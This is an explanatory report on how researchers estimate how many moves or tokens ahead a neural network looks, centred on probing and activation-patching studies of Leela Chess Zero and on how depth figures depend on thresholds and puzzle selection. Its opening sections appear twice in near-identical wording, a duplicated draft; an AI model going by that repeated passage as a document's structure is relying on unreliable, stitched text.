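# Measuring how far ahead a neural network looks from probing and activation-patching results

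## What a lookahead depth figure is meant to measure

Lookahead depth is the number of steps into the future that a neural network represents or uses when it chooses its present output. Networks that play games or write text produce their output one step at a time. A chess network takes in a board and gives a probability to every legal move, while a language model takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Over the past few years, researchers have looked inside such networks for signs that they also carry information about later steps while computing the present one. They often report what they find as a distance, such as seven moves for one network or several tokens for another.

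A conventional chess engine tries a move, then the replies, then the replies to those, and its depth is the number of levels it has searched. Leela Chess Zero, the engine behind much of the research on this question, also runs a search when it competes. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies only Leela's policy network, which goes from a board to move probabilities in a single pass, without search. The pass runs through 15 layers, each of which rewrites a long list of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares. The network is given no future boards and outputs probabilities only for the present move, so it is less clear what it means to say that it looks several moves ahead.

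A lookahead depth figure must be a claim about the network's activations, because any information the network computes about future steps has to be there. "Lookahead depth" could refer to any of three claims, which need different evidence.

### Decoding, using, comparing

In the puzzle that Jenner and colleagues use as their running example, White's only winning move puts a knight on g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Given the starting board, Leela picks the knight move. Does the rook move play any part in the computation that picked the knight move?

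The weakest claim is that the rook move is decodable, meaning that some procedure can determine from the activations alone that a rook will go to h4. A stronger claim is that the network uses this information, so that altering the activations that represent the rook move makes the knight move less likely. The strongest claim is that the network compares futures, meaning that it also represents another line of play and its choice depends on how the two compare.

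Being able to decode a future step from a network's activations is weak evidence that the network looks ahead. In a chess puzzle with one best line, the whole line follows from the board, so the information is already in the input, and a powerful enough decoder could extract it by learning chess itself. Ordinary text has a milder version of this problem, because present words make some later words more likely than others. A decoding result can show that the network has made a future step easier to read than it was in the input, but not whether later layers use it. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) makes the general point that a successful decoder reveals a correlation, and that the network's own predictions may not involve the decoded property. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) goes further, arguing that decoders are useful for little more than generating hypotheses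 because they can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output.

A network can use a representation of a future step without that step determining its output. For example, a representation of the winning continuation can push the network towards the right move but be outweighed by a stronger influence against it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) collects thousands of chess puzzles in which this seems to happen.

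Comparison is the hardest of the three to establish. Jenner and colleagues say they did not test for it, and they reserve the word "search" for it. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, using the terms "forward-looking" and "branch-aware" computation. They trained small language models to find a path through a graph from a fixed start to a fixed goal. Each graph had two correct paths and one decoy, and the three shared no intermediate nodes. On the graphs that a model solved, they measured how much its computation before the answer revealed about the correct path it did not take, and how much it revealed about the decoy. In models with ordinary next-token training, the ratio of the first to the second was about 7.6 for four-node paths and about 1.45 for six-node paths.

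The network retains a trace of the unchosen path, and the trace is weaker when the path is longer. I would not yet say that the network compares the two paths, because a network can represent both without evaluating one against the other.

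## What a lookahead depth figure is meant to measure

Neural networks that play games or write text produce their output one step at a time. A chess network takes in a board and gives a probability to every legal move. A language model takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Over the past few years, researchers have looked inside such networks for signs that they carry information about later steps while computing the current one. The findings are often reported as a lookahead depth, which is how many steps ahead a network represents or uses when it chooses its current output, such as seven moves for one network or several tokens for another.

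A conventional chess engine tries a move, then the replies, then the replies to those, and its lookahead depth is the number of levels it has searched. Leela Chess Zero, the engine used in much of the research on this question, also runs a search when it competes. But *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies only Leela's policy network, which turns a board into move probabilities in a single pass, without search. The pass runs through 15 layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares. Because the network is given no future boards and outputs probabilities only for the current move, it is less clear what it means to say that it looks several moves ahead.

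A lookahead depth figure has to be a statement about a network's activations, since the network can only represent the future there. "Lookahead depth" could refer to any of three claims, which need different evidence.

### Decoding, using, comparing

In the puzzle that Jenner and colleagues use as their running example, White's only winning move puts a knight on g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White then moves a rook to h4, which is checkmate. Given the starting board, Leela picks the knight move. Does the rook move play any part in the computation that picked the knight move?

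The weakest claim is that the rook move is decodable, meaning that some procedure can determine from the activations alone that a rook will go to h4. A stronger claim is that the network uses this information, so that altering the representation of the rook move in the activations makes the knight move less likely. The strongest claim is that the network also represents another line of play, and that its choice of move depends on how the two lines compare.

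A future step can be decodable from a network's activations even if the network neither computed it nor uses it. In a chess puzzle with one best line, the whole line follows from the board, so the information is already in the input, and a powerful enough decoder could extract it by learning chess itself. Ordinary text has a milder version of this problem, because the current words make some later words more likely than others. A decoding result can show that the network has made a future step easier to decode than it was from the input, but not whether later layers use it. Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers* that a successful decoder reveals a correlation and leaves open whether the network's own predictions involve the property. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that decoders can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output, so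 researchers should use them only to generate hypotheses.

A network can use a representation of a future step without that step determining its output. In chess, a representation of the winning continuation can push the network towards the right move but be outweighed by a stronger influence against it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) collects thousands of chess puzzles in which this seems to happen.

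Comparison is the hardest of the three to establish. Jenner and colleagues say they did not test for it, and they reserve the word "search" for it. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, where they separate "forward-looking" from "branch-aware" computation. They trained small language models to find a path through a graph from a fixed start to a fixed goal. Each graph had two correct paths and one decoy, and the three shared no intermediate nodes. On the graphs that a model solved, they measured how much its computation before the answer revealed about the correct path it did not take, and how much it revealed about the decoy. In models with ordinary next-token training, the ratio of the first to the second was about 7.6 for four-node paths and about 1.45 for six-node paths.

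So the network keeps a trace of the path it doesn't choose, and the trace is fainter when the path is longer. This doesn't show that the network compares the two paths, because it could represent both without weighing one against the other. Damaging one line and checking whether the other gains provides better evidence. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) did this with puzzles that offer two about equally good lines, and often found the gain. This result still calls for some caution, because when two moves share nearly all the probability, one has to rise when the other falls.

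### Probes, patches and other interventions

The usual decoder is a probe, a small model that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's activations. In the chess case, they run Leela on many puzzles, save the activations, and train the probe to predict the square where the third move will land. For the puzzle above, a good probe outputs h4 from the activations for the starting board. Its accuracy means little without a baseline, which is the accuracy a probe can reach without the trained network. To get one, Jenner and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on a copy of Leela with random weights. Any accuracy that probe reaches comes from its own training or from information in the input.

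Showing that a network uses information requires changing its activations and watching the output. The main method is activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe as overwriting some activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. For Leela, the experimenter first makes a corrupted board, with one small alteration that changes which move is best. In the running example, the alteration is on h6, two squares up the file from where the rook will land. The experimenter runs Leela on the corrupted board and saves the activations, then runs it on the original board, but at one layer replaces the activations for a single square, say h4, with the saved ones. The rest of the pass continues from there. If the knight move becomes much less likely, the choice depended on something in the original h4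 activations.

Ablation is a cruder method than activation patching. It removes a component's contribution, typically by setting it to zero or to its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The activations encode that the text is English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Zeroing them damages all of this information, whereas patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark and leaves the rest roughly unchanged.

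That selectivity also limits a patching result, which concerns the difference between two particular inputs and holds only for the kind of inputs in the experiment. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) notes that the result depends on the pair of prompts, how the experimenter built the corruption, how much of the network the patch covers, and which measure of behaviour is used. The direction of patching also matters. Patching corrupted activations into a clean run, as in the Leela example, tests whether the original activations were necessary for the output, while patching clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that neither result implies the other.

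Steering adds something to the activations instead of replacing them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it as

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha v,$$

where $h$ is the original activation, $v$ is a direction associated with some behaviour and $\alpha$ is the strength of the push. One common way to get $v$ is to average the activations over cases with the behaviour, average them over cases without it, and subtract. A steering test of lookahead in chess might build a direction from boards where a rook is about to land on h4 two moves later, add it, and see whether the preparatory move gains. Success is evidence of causal influence. It says less about how the network normally works, because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the added vector can disturb several features at once or reach the desired output by a pathway that the network does not ordinarily use.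 And $\alpha$ is up to the experimenter.

The chess papers measure the size of an intervention's effect in log odds. If the network gives the correct move probability $p$, its log odds are $\log(p/(1-p))$, with the natural logarithm. A probability of 50% has log odds of 0, 90% about 2.2, and 99% about 4.6. Log-odds reduction is how far this number falls after the intervention. A reduction of 2 takes a move from 50% to 12%, from 90% to 55%, or from 99% to 93%. The scale treats these drops as equal, which is reasonable for measuring how much evidence the intervention removed but misleading for judging whether the move would change. Cruz describes the measure as a fall in log-probability, which is not quite the same, since log-probability falls by only about 0.06 in the drop from 99% to 93%.

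### From a curve to a number

Papers count future steps in different ways, so this report converts their counts to offsets. An offset is the number of steps from the present output to a future one, so the present output has offset 0. In the running puzzle, the knight move has offset 0, the pawn capture 1 and the rook move 2. A "move" here is one turn by one player, as in the Leela papers, so offset 2 is the player's own next turn. Jenner and colleagues describe the third move as two turns ahead, which matches this convention. Cruz writes "up to seven moves ahead" about the seventh move of a puzzle, which has offset 6. For language models, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also count from zero. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tests predictions up to the eighth following token, which has offset 7 if the first following token is the one the model is about to produce.

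With offsets fixed, an experiment yields a depth profile: the whole curve of probe accuracy, or of causal effect, against offset. A depth figure is what remains after someone has applied a rule to the curve. For probes, let $A(k)$ be the accuracy on the step at offset $k$, $B(k)$ the baseline's score on the same step, and $m$ a margin. Decodability depth is the largest offset at which the probe beats the baseline by more than the margin:

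$$K_{\text{decode}} = \max\{\,k : A(k) - B(k) > m\,\}.$$

For interventions, let $E(k)$ be the effect on the present output of disturbing the representation of the step at offset $k$, and $C(k)$ the effect of a control, some comparable disturbance aimed elsewhere. Causal depth is the largest offset at which the effect exceeds the control by more than a margin $m'$:

$$K_{\text{cause}} = \max\{\,k : E(k) - C(k) > m'\,\}.$$

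Each symbol in these two lines involves a choice that the data do not determine. The margin is the most obvious example. If a probe leads its baseline by 60 percentage points at offset 2, by 12 at offset 4 and by 3 at offset 6, the network has a decodability depth of 6, 4 or 2, depending on whether the margin is 2, 10 or 20 points. Barez and colleagues concede that the thresholds for success in their own framework for evaluating interpretability claims may lack theoretical grounding.

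The definition of accuracy is also a choice. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* counts a prediction as correct when the true token is among the probe's top five, which is easier to achieve than ranking it first. On the causal side, using $E(k)$ assumes that the experimenter knows where the network stores the future step. Jenner and colleagues hypothesized that Leela stores information about a move on the squares the move involves. If a network spread the same information over the whole board, patching one square would have little effect, and the measured causal depth would be too low. The result also depends on how strict the control is. Jenner and colleagues used a strict one. For each puzzle, they took the largest effect from patching any square outside the ones they expected to matter, then averaged those maxima across puzzles. Averaging over all the other squares would have made the control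 easier to exceed.

Both definitions take the largest offset that passes, so they rely on the curve falling steadily, which real curves sometimes do not. In Leela, the opponent's reply at offset 1 shows no outsized causal effect, while the player's next move at offset 2 does. The depth is therefore 2 if we take the largest offset that passes, but 0 if we stop at the first failure. In the path-finding task with paths of four nodes, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that the computation before the answer carried more information about the second intermediate node than about the first, perhaps because the models work backwards from the goal. They compare offsets only within one setting and do not turn their curves into an absolute planning score, which seems reasonable.

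No rule can return an offset that the experiment didn't test. An experiment's ceiling is the largest depth it could have found. A study that stops at the third move of a puzzle has a ceiling of 2, however far ahead the network looks.

### Depth in steps and depth in layers

In most writing on neural networks, "depth" means the number of layers, which is unrelated to lookahead depth. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) uses the word this way when it asks whether models with more layers do more elaborate computation or spread the same computation over more layers. "Effective depth" is then the number of layers that do meaningful work. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, found no sign that the models they studied use more layers on harder problems. Cui and Luo (2026), in *Do Agents Think Deeper?*, studied models that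 use tools to work through a task over many turns, and report that later turns draw on more and deeper layers. Whether or not these findings conflict, neither paper measures how many steps ahead a model looks, although the phrase "think deeper" could suggest otherwise.

The confusion is even more likely in chess, because chess players also talk about depth and mean moves. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) studies Maia-3, an eight-layer network that imitates human play and takes the player's rating as an input. Litman removed the attention heads (components that move information between squares) one at a time, recorded how much each removal changed the score of a given move, and computed the average layer weighted by those changes. Raising the rating from 700 to 2500 moved this average 0.52 to 0.88 layers deeper for moves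 that attack king and queen at once. Litman remarks that the result echoes a finding that human players plan deeper as their expertise grows, but that finding measures depth in moves ahead rather than layers.

In the same paper, Litman compared puzzles with checkmate in one, two and three moves, and measured how much further the solution's average layer shifted with rating than the best alternative move's did. The excess was 0.15, 0.10 and 0.12 layers, with overlapping confidence intervals, so puzzles that need a longer line did not shift more. This is a reason not to treat layer depth as a stand-in for lookahead. However, the comparison covers only how the computation moves as the rating rises, and does not show that a mate in one and a mate in three occupy the same layers at a fixed rating.

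Lookahead depth is likely connected to the number of layers in a network. A network without loops can perform only as many successive operations as its layers allow, so if it works out a line of play one move at a time, its layers limit how far ahead it can look. But this is only an upper limit, and an experimenter still has to measure each quantity separately. In Cruz's probe results, accuracy mostly rises as the probe moves to later layers and falls as the target moves to later turns, and only the second trend is relevant to lookahead depth.

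## Leela Chess Zero and the third move

Jenner and colleagues tested Leela for lookahead at one distance, the third move. They took puzzles with a single winning line and asked whether anything about the third move of that line affects the network's choice of the first.

Leela is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and it treats each of the 64 squares as a language model treats a token. This makes the question testable, because an experimenter can change the activations on one square, such as h4, without directly editing those on the other 63. Each square has a list of 768 activations, which initially encodes the piece on that square and the other squares a piece could reach from there in one move. In every layer, 24 attention heads then move information between squares. After the last layer, the network scores each legal move using only the lists for the square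 the piece leaves and the square where it lands, called the target square.

This way of scoring moves led Jenner and colleagues to look for each future move on its own square too. In the running puzzle, that square is h4.

There was some reason to expect this network to look ahead. Its makers trained it to reproduce the results of an earlier Leela's searches, so it had to learn to find in a single pass moves that the earlier version had needed to search for. A bot using a slightly smaller policy network and no search has reached a rating above 2600 on Lichess, far above most amateurs.

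### How 900,000 puzzles became 22,500

The study started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning first move and a principal variation (the best line of play for both sides) at least three moves long. Many of these puzzles are easy to solve by recognising a familiar pattern. In a post about the project, Jenner and colleagues recall that their early results on tactics puzzles were noisy, with effects that were often small, and became cleaner as soon as they removed the easy puzzles.

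They filtered the puzzles using a second, much weaker network called Little Demon 2, which has 390,000 parameters against Leela's 109 million. They kept a puzzle only if the weak network gave each of the player's moves in the principal variation at most 10% probability, Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%, and the weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%. This left 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the original set, in which the player's moves are hard to find but Leela finds them, and the opponent's reply is obvious.

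Leela has to solve the puzzle because there is only one right line and many wrong ones, so if the network fails, an experimenter doesn't know which future move to look for. The opponent's reply has to be obvious for a similar reason. Jenner explained in *38.3*, an episode of the AXRP podcast (Filan, 2024), that if the opponent had two good replies, the player's next move would depend on which one the opponent chose, and there would be no single third move to test.

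The team chose these thresholds by looking at a few puzzles, and did not tune them to the later experiments' results. The filtering selects for difficulty and success. Sandmann and colleagues, who repeated the analyses on other puzzles, add that it does not select for lookahead mechanisms inside the network. The effects below therefore did not have to appear.

### Corruptions that a weaker network overlooks

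The choice of corrupted board affects what activation patching can detect. When Jenner and colleagues used a random other puzzle, many parts of the network seemed important, which did little to narrow the search. They got more useful results by making small changes by hand that altered the best move for a reason that was hard to spot. The weak network let them find such changes automatically.

For each puzzle, a program generates a few hundred candidate boards. Each differs from the original by one change, which adds a pawn, removes a pawn, or moves some other piece to an empty square. The program then applies four rules:

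1. Keep a board only if Leela's probability for the original best move falls below 10%.
2. Discard it if the weak network's log odds for that move fall by more than 0.2. Such changes often spoil the move in an obvious way, for example by putting an enemy pawn where it attacks the target square.
3. Discard it if Leela rates the player's position as clearly better than before, because the old best move may then have lost out to a new and stronger one.
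4. Of the boards left, pick the one that changes the weak network's move probabilities least.

This produces a pair of boards that the weak network treats almost alike and Leela treats very differently. In the running example, the change is on h6, where a pawn would stand between the rook on h4 and the black king. Leela normally also receives past boards as input. Inventing an altered history for every corrupted board would have been difficult, so the team first retrained the network to work without any history and found that it played as well as before.

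The method isolates what Leela computes and the weak network doesn't. That probably includes lookahead, but it could also include any pattern too subtle for a network of 390,000 parameters to detect.

### Patching the third move's square

Jenner and colleagues used a clean and a corrupted board for each puzzle, patched one square in one layer at a time, and recorded how far the log odds of the correct first move fell. In the running puzzle, the most influential square changes from layer to layer. In early layers it is h6, the square where the two boards differ. In late layers it is g6, because the network computes its score for the knight move partly from there. Both effects follow from the architecture and would appear in a network with no lookahead. In the middle layers, the most influential square is h4, where no move has been played yet.

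The pattern holds on average over the whole set. In layer 10, patching the third move's target square reduces the log odds of the correct move by 1.88. That is enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 13%, but not enough to change a move that Leela was nearly certain of. The reduction is similar in size to the minimum from switching to the corrupted board entirely, which is 2.2 because the filters require the correct move's probability to fall from above 50% to below 10% in every puzzle.

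The control is the largest effect among 61 squares, excluding the corrupted square and the first move's target. It averages 0.55, so the gap is hard to explain by the third move landing in a busy part of the board. The same pattern appears when the team measures Leela's estimated chance of winning, a separate output of the same network.

The effect varies a lot from puzzle to puzzle, which the average does not show. Jenner told Filan that the effects are large where they occur but not very consistent, and that some of the filtered puzzles show no effect. The team looked through some of these by hand and could explain why the effect was missing, though Jenner accepted that this might not convince anyone else.

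Jenner and colleagues are unsure why the opponent's reply shows no outsized effect. One possibility is that the reply is too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation. Another is that hiding the opponent's best reply from the network would not lower its rating of the first move. The reply's effect is also hard to isolate, because in 83% of the puzzles the reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. But in the other 3,800 or so puzzles, where the two squares differ, the reply's square still has no outsized effect.

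### From h4 back to g6

If information about the rook move is on h4, and the network uses g6 to score the knight move, attention heads have to carry the information from h4 to g6. For each square, a head computes 64 weights, which set how much information that square takes from each square on the board, so a head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights. When Jenner and colleagues patched the network's 360 heads one at a time, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than any other. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest weight was the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's, or from h4 to g6 in the running puzzle.

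In over a tenth of the puzzles, setting this one weight to zero cut the correct move's log odds by at least 1.5, which is enough to lower its probability from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. A single pass through Leela involves about 1.5 million attention weights, so such a large effect from one of them is remarkable. The timing also fits the patching results, in which the third move's square is important around layers 10 and 11 and the first move's square matters instead after layer 12.

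This is the most specific evidence in the paper that the network uses the third move to choose the first, but it covers a minority of puzzles. In most puzzles, the fall was smaller than 1.5, so L12H12 is unlikely to be the only route. The result also rests mainly on puzzles where the opponent captures on the square where the first move landed. When the first and second moves land on different squares, zeroing the other 4,095 weights does more damage than zeroing the one from the third move's square. The authors suggest that the head may do a different job in those positions.

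Other heads are relevant to what happens after the third move. The team inspected attention weights on random boards and found 22 heads whose weights concentrate on squares a knight's move away, 27 that follow the bishop's moves and 29 that follow the rook's. They suspected that the network uses these piece-movement heads to work out what a piece will do once it reaches its future square.

To test this, they took puzzles whose principal variation continues past the third move. If the third move was a rook move, they zeroed the weights that carry information out of its target square in all the rook heads. They kept the link back to the rook's starting square so that the network could still represent the move. In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds of the best first move fell by at least 1.5. Doing the same in the heads for other pieces, or on a random square, had little effect.

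This experiment comes closer than any of their others to showing a depth beyond offset 2, because the consequences of the third move lie in later play, but it doesn't establish one. The ablation cuts off information about everything the rook could reach from its new square, rather than about a particular fifth move. The authors also note that these heads probably serve many simpler functions unrelated to lookahead.

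### What the probe is given and what it predicts

The patching and ablation results show that the third move's square matters, but not what the network stores there. For that, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe whose form imitates the way L12H12 computes its weights. It assigns each square $y$ a probability of being the third move's target:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\left(h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V\, h_{t_1} + c\right)$$

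Here $t_1$ and $t_3$ are the target squares of the first and third moves, $h_y$ is the list of activations on square $y$ after a given layer, $U$ and $V$ are matrices that the probe learns, and $c$ is a learned constant. On the running puzzle it works as follows:

1. Take the first move's target square, g6, from Leela's own output.
2. Multiply the 768 activations on g6 by $V$, which reduces them to 32 numbers.
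3. Multiply the activations on each of the 64 squares by $U$, which reduces each list to 32 numbers as well.
4. For every square, multiply its 32 numbers by the 32 from g6, pair by pair, and add up the products. This gives one score per square.
5. Convert the 64 scores into probabilities with the softmax function. The square with the highest probability is the prediction, and here it should be h4.

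A second probe of the same form then uses the predicted target square to predict the square the piece moves from, which is d4 in this puzzle.

The team trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Accuracy peaks at 92% after layer 12. The same probe on a copy of Leela with random weights reaches 15%. Both figures are for the target square alone, although the abstract describes the result as predicting the move.

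Leela solves every puzzle in the set, so the probe always starts from the target square of the correct first move. Its 92% accuracy shows that you can decode the target square of the third move from the activations if you know that of the first. It doesn't show that you can decode the third move without knowing the first, or that the network arrived at the third move before it settled on the first. Knowing the first move's target square doesn't explain the high accuracy by itself, because the random-network probe starts from the same square and gets only 15% of the puzzles right.

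Removing from the activations exactly what the probe detects would combine the two kinds of evidence. Jenner told Filan that subtracting the probe's direction often harms Leela's play, but that random changes to the activations can harm it about as much. The team also had no result in which adding a direction from the probe made Leela choose a different move. So the paper shows that the third move is decodable and that its target square has a causal effect, but not that the network uses the representation the probe decodes. Jenner considered the interventions the more robust evidence, but thought they need some interpretation before they count as evidence about future moves.

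### One result, several numbers

At offset 2, the probe beats its baseline by 77 percentage points, and patching beats its control by 1.33 in log odds. Both margins are large enough that the choice of cutoff hardly matters, and they support a lookahead depth of at least 2 in the selected positions.

The patching, L12H12 and probe experiments tested no further than two moves ahead, so their results don't establish two as Leela's maximum. This limit comes partly from the puzzles, because a typical principal variation in the set contains two moves by the player and so ends at the third move. Cruz later extended the tests as far as the seventh move.

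The finding has also been reported with different numbers. The abstract of the paper by Jenner and colleagues describes a move "2 turns ahead", whereas *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) summarises the same result as representations of moves "up to three ply ahead". A ply is one turn by one player, so three ply ahead would literally mean offset 3, the opponent's second reply, which Jenner and colleagues didn't test. Nainani, Watts and colleagues presumably counted the present move as the first ply.

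Chess players usually count a turn by each side as one move, but Jenner and colleagues note in a footnote that they never use "move" in this sense. By the players' count, the running puzzle is a mate in two, and the rook move comes one full move after the knight move. People who agree about the evidence could therefore describe the same h4 result as looking one, two or three moves ahead. The safest wording is that the network uses information about the player's own next turn.

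Nainani and colleagues describe this line of work as "horizon-bound", meaning that the researchers fix in advance how far ahead to look. The description is fair here, because the paper's design set the distance at 2. The experiments show that the network passes the test at that distance.

### What the selection does to the result

In the first version of their paper, Jenner and colleagues called their findings an "existence proof" of learned lookahead. For that purpose, it is reasonable to study only the positions where lookahead is most likely. It becomes a problem if someone quotes the depth found in those positions as a property of Leela in general.

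The team kept only solved puzzles, which excluded every position where Leela might have followed a wrong line, or found the right one and played something else. The filter also favours sacrifices. The first and second moves share a target square in 47% of the original puzzles and 83% of the filtered ones, probably because sacrifices are hard for the weak network to find. The effects are generally much stronger when the two moves share a target square, so a set with the original proportions would probably have given averages below 1.88 and 92%. In the discussion under their post, Jenner and colleagues add that the mechanisms seem much less common in random positions, but this is an impression rather than a measurement. Jenner told Filan he guesses that some lookahead is always happening but often has little influence because simpler rules already settle the move.

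Keeping only puzzles with a single best line also removes the positions that could show whether Leela compares alternatives. Jenner described to Filan an informal test on a few hand-made puzzles with two winning first moves. When the team disrupted either move alone, Leela still rated the position as winning. When they disrupted both, the rating fell by more than the two separate effects added together, as you'd expect if the network represents that either move is enough. The team never turned this into a proper experiment because such puzzles are hard to find automatically.

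A reader of the post by Jenner and colleagues raised another objection, that even in the selected puzzles Leela may have learned to recognise whole tactical patterns several moves long. For example, it could have learned that a knight move to g6 tends to work when the king is on h8 and a rook can reach the h-file, but fails when an enemy knight guards h4. Such a network would also need information about h4, so disrupting that square would damage its choice in the same way. The reader concluded that these methods can't distinguish a learned pattern from a general procedure that steps through future positions.

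The reply was that the two lie on a continuum, from memorising one arrangement of pieces to applying a rule that covers every kind of checkmate, and that Leela is probably somewhere in the middle. The best evidence for this is that the same attention heads play a part in many positions. The reader proposed training a network to predict both the best move and whether there is a forced mate, but leaving one tactical pattern out of the mate examples. If the network can look ahead, it should still detect mates that use that pattern, because it can find the moves and assess where they lead.

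The objection doesn't change the figure of 2, because information about h4 affects the choice of the knight move on either account, but it does limit how far the figure generalises. A network that relies on learned patterns would reach offset 2 only in positions similar to those it trained on, while one with a general procedure should also reach it in combinations it had never seen.

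## Leela and the seventh move

The claim that Leela looks "up to seven moves ahead" comes from Cruz. Jenner and colleagues had tested the third move, and Cruz repeated their tests on the fifth and seventh moves of longer puzzles (offsets 4 and 6).

### Sorting puzzles by their squares

Cruz sorts puzzles by where the moves land. Each move gets a digit, and moves that land on the same square get the same digit. In the running puzzle, the knight goes to g6 (1), the pawn takes it on g6 (1) and the rook goes to h4 (2), so the puzzle belongs to set 112. In set 123, all three moves land on different squares. In a five-move puzzle from set 11223, the player often sacrifices a piece on one square and another on a second, then finishes on a third.

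The notation ignores the squares that pieces start from. To check whether this mattered, Cruz split set 112 by starting squares and found about the same patching effects in each part.

The sorting matters because patching acts on squares rather than moves. In set 11231, the fifth move lands on the same square as the first, so patching that square disturbs both moves, and we can't tell how much of the effect comes from the fifth. Cruz therefore required the seventh move in the seven-move puzzles to land on a different square from the player's three earlier moves.

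The five-move puzzles come from the dataset that Jenner and colleagues built. Hard seven-move puzzles are rarer, so Cruz used the full Lichess collection of about four million puzzles and loosened the filters. The weak network could now give the first move a probability of up to 20%, and it no longer had to find the opponent's reply. This produced about 2,200 puzzles, a tenth as many as in the original study.

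Leela still had to assign at least 50% probability to each of the first three moves, but the filter Cruz describes sets no condition on its accuracy on the fifth and seventh. Some of these puzzles may end in a move that Leela would not choose even when given the position just before it, and there is little reason to expect a network to represent such a move six moves early. The average effect at the seventh move could therefore be lower than the effect in lines where Leela can find every move.

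Dividing 2,200 puzzles into sets by which moves share a landing square leaves few puzzles in each. In theory, the landing squares of five moves can coincide in 52 patterns and those of seven moves in 877, although many of these are impossible on a real board. Cruz analysed only sets with at least 50 puzzles, because effects vary so much between puzzles that the average of a smaller set would be unreliable. The seventh-move results therefore cover the common patterns but omit many rarer ones.

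### A fifth move that matters in some puzzles

Patching the fifth move's square strongly affects the choice of the first move in set 11223, and the effect is barely visible in set 11233. The fifth move is equally far ahead in both sets, and both lines begin with two moves to the same square. But in 11223 the player's fifth move goes to a new square, while in 11233 it goes to the square that the opponent has just moved to, usually to recapture.

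Cruz proposes that the effect of patching a future move depends on this local pattern. In the table, A, B and C stand for different squares, and each pattern covers the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move.

| Pattern | What happens | Examples | Effect of patching the last square |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAC | The opponent replies on the player's square, and the player then moves elsewhere | 112, 11223 | Largest |
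| ABC | All three moves land on different squares | 123, 11234 | Intermediate |
| ACC | The player moves to the square that the opponent has just moved to | 122, 11233 | Smallest |

The ordering holds for the third and fifth moves. It holds only loosely for the seventh, where ACC is still the weakest but AAC and ABC are about equal. The comparison for the seventh move also works only between sets whose earlier moves follow the same pattern.

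Leela therefore has a different depth profile for each kind of puzzle. If the cutoff is set so that the fifth move passes in the 11223 set but fails in the 11233 set, the network has a causal depth of 4 in the first and 2 in the second. An average over both sets would mostly reflect how many puzzles of each kind the dataset contained.

L12H12, the attention head that carries information from the third move's square back to the first's, matters more in lines that end in checkmate. Another head that Cruz identified, L12H17, does similar work mainly in lines that don't end in mate, and only in longer puzzles. The running puzzle belongs to set 112 and ends in mate, so it is about the most favourable example for L12H12.

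There is some evidence that Leela reuses the same components at different distances. In set 11223, head L12H12 carries information from the fifth move's square to the third's and directly to the first's. Cruz infers that the head responds to the AAC pattern wherever it occurs in a line, whether at moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 or 5 to 7. Set 12334 is an exception. It ends in AAC, so the head should carry information from the fifth move, but it does so mostly from the third.

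If the inference is broadly right, it is evidence against the idea that Leela has memorised whole combinations of a fixed length, because the same mechanism works at several distances. The mechanism could still work by recognising shapes, such as a capture followed by a move elsewhere. Cruz concedes that the experiments can't show whether the network is planning or doing "sophisticated pattern matching".

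### How small an effect can count

The evidence that Leela looks ahead to the seventh move is weak. Cruz describes the patching effect as "small but not negligible for most of the puzzle sets", with large variation between them. In set 1123456, the probe for the seventh move's square does only slightly better than the same probe on a random network. Ablating L12H12's link from the seventh move's square to the first's has a small effect in three sets. For set 1123456, Cruz concludes that the seventh move is probably at the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

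The figure of seven therefore rests on the weakest effect that Cruz counted, and Cruz gives no numerical threshold for a negligible effect. A slightly stricter reader could count effects only up to the fifth move on the same curves.

For comparison, patching the third move's square reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. In the interview with Filan, Jenner said that where the interventions work, they often lower a move's probability from 50% or 60% to around 10%, which is a log-odds reduction of 2.2 to 2.6. A hypothetical reduction of 0.2 would lower the probability from 50% to 45%.

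Filan had asked how big an effect needs to be before it supports the explanation. Jenner didn't give a threshold but compared the effect with that of an equally large intervention at a random place in the network, which often does nothing. I think this is the right comparison. By that standard, even a small effect can be real if the control effect is smaller still and there are enough puzzles to measure both. So it's defensible to say that some information about the seventh move's square reaches the output, but much harder to defend the claim that the seventh move often decides what Leela plays.

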